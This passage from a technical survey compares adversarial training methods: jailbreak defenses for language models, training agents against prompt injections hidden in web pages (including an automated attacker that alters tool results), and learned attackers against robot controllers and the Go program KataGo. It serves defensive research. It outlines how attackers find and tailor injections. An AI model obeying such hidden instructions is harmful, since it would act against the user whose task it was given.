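| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.9% | 67.5% | 54.0% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
| Self-play | 13.8% | 19.2% | 21.3% | 94.8% | 22.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.3% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 10.5% | 31.2% | 5.0% | 93.6% | 25.7% |
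| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 94.8% | 35.0% |
| Self-play | 16.5% | 48.4% | 21.7% | 96.4% | 35.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.5% | 22.8% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 32.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 28.9% | 86.5% | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.5% |

Latent adversarial training stopped more attacks than self-play on both models, but the Llama version refused nearly every XSTest question. A model that hardly answers anything isn't useful, so self-play is the better choice on these figures.

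That result is hard to reconcile with the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. The two tests used different base models and questions, and the developers of the competing method ran this one. They say that latent adversarial training is sensitive to details such as which layers the trainer perturbs, so poor settings may partly explain the result. The same Llama model answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are more elaborate. Perhaps it had learned to refuse short, direct questions, much as R2D2's model had learned to refuse commands.

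The table doesn't show that online training is better in general, either. On Llama, circuit breakers did better than self-play against HarmBench and DAN but worse against WildJailbreak, with about the same number of needless refusals. On Qwen, they had almost no effect. All the attacks in the table are fixed sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on the original and self-play models, so we don't know which kind of training holds up better against an attacker who studies the finished model.

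Their other experiment, which is better controlled, compares self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attack prompts. The defender writes new answers in both cases, and only the source of the prompts differs. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations.

| Model | HarmBench attacks, fixed prompts / self-play | WildJailbreak attacks, fixed prompts / self-play | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered, fixed prompts / self-play |
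|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3% / 17.8% | 65.5% / 53.9% | 98.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% / 16.1% | 56.6% / 48.9% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.4% / 6.4% | 50.5% / 37.2% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% / 14.4% | 25.9% / 21.4% | 94.1% / 93.6% |

The live attacker helped consistently on WildJailbreak but hardly at all on HarmBench. The requests that the attacker rewrote in training came from WildJailbreak, so the gains may depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. Self-play also trained on 50% more samples.

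A learning attacker produces more varied prompts if the defender learns too. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. Trainers who collect attacks against one frozen model may therefore end up with many versions of the same attack.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

An agent that browses the web or reads email faces prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material it reads. The agent should ignore these instructions and finish the user's task. Transitions also matter here, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may open a page or send a message that no stored example contains.

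*PIPETTE* (2026) describes two ways to train a model against prompt injection before deployment. Methods such as StruQ and SecAlign use injections that people wrote by hand or built from templates. The other approach, now common, is to run an automated attacker against the initial model and train the model on the injections that work. This finds more varied attacks, but they are tailored to the model as it was before training.

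*AdvSim2Real* (2026) alternates between updating the attacker and updating the agent, and stores the attacks it finds. It then runs the current agent on the stored attacks to get new outcomes. Training takes place in a simulated web, where a fixed model predicts what each page will show. Another method, ARLAS, trains the agent against all earlier versions of its attacker in environments that carry out the agent's actions.

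OpenAI has published the largest experiment of this kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. The attacker may alter one tool result, such as a web page, or a few unprotected files, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task.

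A smaller test compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its draft attacks, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks kept out of training. This supports online training more directly than the production results do, although the test covered injections in chat messages, not web pages.

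OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning prompts for its production model GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in much more than this training, so the gain can't all be credited to it. On whole groups of attacks and tasks left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These groups include the stronger half of GPT-Red's successful attacks, since OpenAI trained on the weaker half.

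In a separate exercise modelled on a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks, so an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, but people had written those for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

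## How do these methods compare with training against an adversary online?

Many of the methods so far try to get the effect of a live adversary without running one. The best-known method that runs one is ATLA, the alternating training method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*.

### The agent and the adversary take turns

ATLA repeats four steps:

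1. The trainer freezes the agent and runs it in the environment. At each time step, the adversary receives the true state and outputs a small change, the trainer clips the change to the perturbation box, and the agent acts on the result.
2. PPO updates the adversary, whose reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
3. The trainer freezes the adversary and runs the agent again, still under attack.
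4. PPO updates the agent, using the false observations it acted on and the rewards it earned.

In the published experiments, the agent and the adversary alternate, with one update per turn. Each turn needs new episodes, so the method roughly doubles the number of environment steps. The adversary doesn't need access to the agent's weights or gradients, because the agent is frozen during the adversary's turn and behaves like part of the environment.

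If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal solution under mild conditions. Optimizing the agent against a fixed adversary is harder, because several true states may produce the same observation, so a policy with memory has an advantage.

The paper illustrates this on a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary can replace the agent's true cell with a neighbouring one. The agent uses a table of the best move for each cell rather than a neural network, but it still repeatedly walks into a trap under the learned attack. A solver for partially observable problems found a policy with only eight memory states that earns nearly the full reward under the same attack.

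The next table gives the lowest average score under six kinds of attack, including hundreds of learned adversaries. The researchers trained 21 agents of each kind and reported results for the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Consistency penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
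| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and the penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Without memory, alternating training (ATLA) did worse than the penalty on all four robots. (This is based on the paper's printed scores, which contradict its text for Hopper and Walker2d.) The gap was small on Hopper and very large on Ant, where the adversary has to learn to control 111 readings. With memory, ATLA did better than the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d. Memory alone is not a defence, since plain PPO agents with memory scored between −886 and 1,259.

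The full combination did best on every robot, but the table has no agent trained with memory and the penalty but without an adversary, so the scores don't show how much the adversary added. The best evidence that it added something comes from Hopper, where no weight on the penalty matched the ATLA agent, and the largest weight cut the no-attack score to 1,436.

### Choosing the harmful action first

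ATLA's adversary has to choose a value for every number in the observation. For an Atari agent that means 28,224 numbers, although the agent has at most 18 actions to choose from. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the attack into two easier parts. Their method, PA-AD, works as follows:

1. A learned network, the director, receives the true state and picks the action that it wants the agent to take.
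2. A gradient search looks inside the perturbation box for the observation that brings the agent closest to that action.
3. The agent acts on this observation, and the environment moves on.
4. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed and learns from it.

With the car at (0.30, −0.05), the director might choose "right", and one gradient step finds the reading (0.20, −0.15) that makes the agent take that action. Only the director needs reinforcement learning, and it has only as many choices as the agent has actions. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities.

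Sun and colleagues prove that, in principle, this split still allows the attacker to find a worst-case attack. Among all the behaviours that an attacker can cause, at least one of the worst comes from pushing the agent as far as the budget allows in some direction, so it is enough to learn that direction and push as far as possible. The proof assumes that both parts find their exact optimum, which a trained director and a gradient search only approximate.

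The split made a large difference in Atari. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, PA-AD cut a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21. ATLA's adversary, with the same number of training steps, only cut it to 20, so the agent would have looked robust if tested with that adversary alone. A one-step gradient attack on the preferred action cut it to −10. In Road Runner, PA-AD cut the agent's score from 46,278 to 0, while the next best attack cut it to 5,765.

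PA-AD also defeated agents that had seemed robust. ATLA's best Ant agent, which used memory and the penalty, scored 3,765 against ATLA's own adversary but only 220 against PA-AD. When Sun and colleagues used PA-AD as the adversary in alternating training, a method called PA-ATLA, the resulting agent scored 2,986 against PA-AD.

PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, which ATLA's adversary does not, but it isn't always the stronger attack. A plain PPO agent on HalfCheetah scored −356 under PA-AD and −660 under ATLA's adversary. The Hopper agent trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under ATLA's adversary. An agent trained against one live adversary can therefore do worse against another.

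### Why learned attackers find more

Most gradient attacks choose each perturbation for the current step without planning ahead. Suppose a car receives a penalty of 50 for driving into a ditch that begins 25 centimetres to the right of the centre line. An ordinary critic scores a wrong turn as if the car will then steer back, so in the middle of the lane one wrong turn barely lowers the score, and a gradient attack gains little by causing it. A learned attacker is trained to maximise its reward over the whole episode, so it can find the constant false reading that makes the car settle at 30 centimetres, in the ditch.

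Learned adversaries can also cause worse failures than stopping the agent. On Ant, the strongest earlier attack cut the score of a robot trained with plain PPO to 268, while ATLA's adversary cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

But a learned attacker's strength depends on how it was trained. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six defended agents and attacked each with 432 PA-AD adversaries that differed only in their training settings. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one agent had little overlap with those that worked best against another. A study that tries only a few settings may therefore rate an agent as robust because none of them produced a strong attacker against that agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, compared with between 30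 and 216 in earlier studies.

They also recommend against averaging scores over attackers. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median score collapsed under some of the 432 attackers, while another agent never did. They suggest using the lowest score instead, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers if rare failures are tolerable.

Tests of this kind take a lot of computation. In a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), testing one method on one robot took about 1,382 hours of processor time, although each agent had trained in two to three hours. The attackers also have to learn in the environment, so a trainer who avoids an online adversary during training will still need one to find out whether the defence works. A trainer who has only logged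 data can't run that test.

### Ten training methods on four robots

Nakanishi and colleagues compared the main methods on the same four robots. The table shows each agent's lowest average score across eight attacks, with the number of environment steps (in millions) in brackets. The alternating version of SAC trains a SAC agent against an adversary that learns with PPO. The table includes both variants of VALT, which computes the adversary's perturbations from stored transitions.

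| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −128 (5) | 871 (5) | 540 (5) | −404 (10) |
| PPO, consistency penalty | 2,839 (5) | 1,528 (5) | 281 (5) | 3,196 (10) |
| PPO, ATLA | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| PPO, PA-ATLA | 3,235 (10) | 1,020 (10) | 1,625 (10) | 2,700 (20) |
| PPO, WocaR-RL | 1,566 (2) | 1,575 (2) | 3,791 (2) | −637 (10) |
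| Plain SAC | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
| SAC, consistency penalty | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC, alternating | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
| SAC, VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| SAC, VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

The ATLA, PA-ATLA and VALT agents also trained with a consistency penalty, except for ATLA and both VALT variants on Walker2d. Alternating SAC used the penalty only on HalfCheetah and Ant.

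The PPO rows come closest to isolating the effect of the adversary. Adding ATLA to the penalty raised the worst score on HalfCheetah and Hopper and lowered it on Ant. On Walker2d, ATLA alone did far better than the penalty alone. But each ATLA agent trained for twice as many steps, and the table has no penalty-only agent trained for that long.

With SAC, the alternating agent beat the penalty only on Hopper, and it needed between 4 and 11 times as many environment steps. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the two networks have to improve at matching rates to reach a stable balance, which is hard to achieve in practice. VALT-EPS and VALT-SOFT compute the adversary from stored transitions instead of training a separate one. VALT-EPS beat alternating SAC on all four robots, although the difference on Hopper is negligible, and VALT-SOFT beat it on three.

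Comparisons between PPO and SAC agents are less informative about the defences, because the base algorithm also affects the score. On Hopper, SAC without any defence scored 2,979, more than any of the defended PPO agents. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS scored 4,647 to ATLA's 3,504 with a tenth of the steps, but much of that lead may also come from the base algorithm. VALT-EPS has the highest worst score on HalfCheetah and Hopper, penalised SAC has it on Walker2d, and penalised PPO has it on Ant, so no alternating method ranks first on any of these robots.

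Each number comes from 20 episodes of one agent, the median agent trained with that method. On HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent leads the penalised PPO agent by 665 points, with a standard error of about 370 that counts only variation between episodes. A different pair of training runs could easily reverse this lead. On Ant, scores vary much less between episodes, so these two agents clearly differ, but agents from two other training runs might not.

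Nakanishi and colleagues also wrote and tuned the SAC versions of the competing methods, because none had been published, and they may have had less practice with alternating SAC than with their own method. The agents also didn't all use the same network, since PPO agents had memory where the original code offered it. Finally, counting environment steps leaves out computation. VALT-EPS saves steps by running a gradient search in its updates, which is worthwhile on a physical robot but less so in a fast simulator.

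### Equal steps and equal networks

Andam and colleagues removed some of these differences by training every agent with PPO for 2 million steps, using the same small network without memory, and testing each defence alone. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from trajectories that the agent has already collected.

It starts from the worst-case action probabilities that RADIAL uses with PPO, the lowest possible for good actions and the highest for bad ones. The trainer divides each by the probability the action had when the agent took it, and multiplies the ratios along the trajectory:

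$$\rho=\prod_{k}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

Returns weighted by ρ estimate the agent's return under attack. The loss penalises either a low estimate or a large gap between the estimate and the clean return. Suppose an attack can lower the probability of every good action from 0.5 to 0.4. Each action then has a ratio of 0.8, and multiplying the ratios gives a weight of 0.51 for three actions but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100, so long stretches contribute almost nothing. Advis therefore uses short stretches, rescales the weights and raises the perturbation budget gradually.

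The paper describes some of these estimates as unbiased, which is doubtful for continuous actions. The method picks a separate worst case for each recorded action, so the resulting probabilities need not belong to any single policy or add up to one. Reweighting also gives no information about states that the agent reaches only under attack. The experiments are the better reason to take the method seriously. They give the lowest score across all the learned attackers, and training times on HalfCheetah:

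| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 | 2.2 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 | 2.4 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 | 2.5 |
| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 | 2.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 | 4.6 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 | 0.9–1.7 |

The penalty outperformed ATLA on all three robots, by a wide margin on HalfCheetah. It also outperformed PA-ATLA on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but did much worse than PA-ATLA on Walker2d.

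Two million steps may be too few for alternating training, since Nakanishi and colleagues used 10 million on these robots. The ATLA agents scored between 3,261 and 6,132 without an attack, so they had learned to move well, and the short training more likely left their adversaries weak. Data collection also took twice as long for ATLA as for the penalty, which suggests that the 2 million steps didn't include the adversary's episodes. If so, ATLA had the advantage of extra data, though its training may still have been too short.

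Advis's lead also has weaknesses. The researchers chose each method's settings using the same attackers that produced the final scores. On Walker2d, Advis beats the penalty only when scores are averaged over about the worst 2% of attackers or fewer. The penalty does better over a wider group.

Testing each method alone also leaves out the strongest combinations. In the companion paper, adding the consistency penalty to WocaR-RL raised its worst score from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah, from 596 to 1,151 on Hopper and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this by deriving bounds on the damage an attack can do, which include both WocaR-RL's loss and the penalty. They also correct the constant in the original consistency bound.

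They also replace the fixed weight on the penalty with one that rises when the estimated damage exceeds a tolerated share of the clean return and falls otherwise. With the plain penalty, the changing weight raised the worst score to 4,802 on HalfCheetah and 3,866 on Walker2d but slightly lowered it on Hopper. All of these agents collected their data without an adversary. The paper doesn't include agents trained in alternation with an adversary, so the best version of ATLA, which uses memory and the penalty, remains untested under these conditions.

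None of these studies holds the data, the network and the computation fixed at once. Andam and colleagues keep the network and the number of steps nearly the same, but training times differ fivefold, partly because Advis ran more copies of the environment in parallel. The data can't be identical, because an online adversary changes which states the agent visits. An experiment could still give both kinds of training the same processor time and the same total number of steps, counting the adversary's steps.

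The strength of the online attack also affects robustness. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against attacks of one constant strength lost much of their protection when attacks were much weaker or stronger. Drawing the strength at random during training protected agents across a wider range of strengths. A trainer who perturbs stored observations could also draw the strength at random, with no extra computation.

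### Stored attacks and live attackers in Go

The board game Go allows a different comparison, between training on known attack positions and training against an opponent that keeps finding new attacks. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but an earlier attack beat it in 97% of games. The attack led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, without KataGo recognising the danger. Amateurs can learn both to use this "cyclic" attack and to defend against it.

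Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested two main defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already introduced the first in December 2022, by starting some of KataGo's self-play training games from positions taken from the attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent, and no adversary took part in them.

The second defence applied alternating training to Go. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

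Both defences worked against the attacks used in training. KataGo's seeded training stopped the original adversary completely. In the nine-round version, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the previous round's adversary, and it kept beating earlier adversaries.

Both then failed against new adversaries, whose win rates are in the table. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

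| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

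The new adversaries took far less computation than the systems they attacked. The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs, took 6% of the computation that went into KataGo. The separately trained adversary took less than 5% of the computation that went into the nine-round version, but it became less effective when KataGo searched more.

These results don't establish which defence is better. Training against a live adversary may have helped a little at the highest level of search, where the attackers won 42% of games instead of 56%, but the attackers had different amounts of training. The nine-round version was also trained on far more adversarial games, so any advantage could come from the number of games rather than the live adversary.

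A likely reason for the failure is that the adversaries were too similar. Each started from the previous round's network, and all used cyclic attacks with differences a human would hardly notice. KataGo learned to counter each version but not cyclic attacks in general. Tseng and colleagues also replaced its convolutional network with a transformer, which cyclic attacks beat too, so the type of network was not the cause.

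The experiment shows that a live adversary can train for nine rounds without exposing the weakness that the next adversary will use. Go should have been a favourable case, because a program can defend itself there without playing worse in ordinary games. The experiment does not measure resistance to false observations, because Go opponents make legal moves and cannot falsify the board.

### Costs and failures by family

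The table sets alternating training beside the other families of methods. Costs are in addition to ordinary training.

| Family | Cost | Data needed | Threat covered | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalties and overlap losses | A search or bound calculation in each update, no extra steps | The agent's own clean experience | False observations within a fixed budget | Learned attackers, such as the one that cut penalised SAC on Ant to 68 |
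| Distillation into a robust student | A second network, usually with a search in each update | Recorded states and a teacher's preferred actions | False observations within a fixed budget | The student copies choices that are good only without an attack |
| Offline smoothing with cautious critics | Several critics and perturbed copies of stored states | A log with rewards that covers the states reached under attack | Small false observations | Gradient attacks still remove much of the score |
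| Adversarial training on demonstrations | Perturbed images in each update | Demonstrations, or only their images | Patches, noise or lighting like those in training | New kinds of patch, or a policy that ignores colour |
| Worst-case value estimates (WocaR-RL, VALT, Advis) | Bounds or a search in each update, sometimes another network | Clean experience, partly perturbed for VALT | False observations that add up over an episode | Wrong values in unvisited states, or collapse from too much pessimism |
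| Worst-case labels for recorded games | Extra regression on the log | Games that contain strong replies | Stronger opponents | Lost every Connect Four game to a perfect opponent |
| Fine-tuning under joint faults | A million or more steps and a search for faults | Offline data and a simulator | Faults that last a whole episode | Faults that change at every step |
| Perturbed embeddings or activations in language models | Several extra passes through the model in each update | Harmful prompts with safe and harmful answers | Jailbreaks | Needless refusals |
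| Alternating training | About twice the steps with PPO, 4 to 11 times with SAC | An environment where failures are acceptable | Attacks planned over an episode | A different learned attacker, such as PA-AD against ATLA on Ant |
| Repeated rounds against a live Go opponent | New training for both players in every round | Unlimited games | Attacks like those already found | New adversaries trained with under 5% of the computation |
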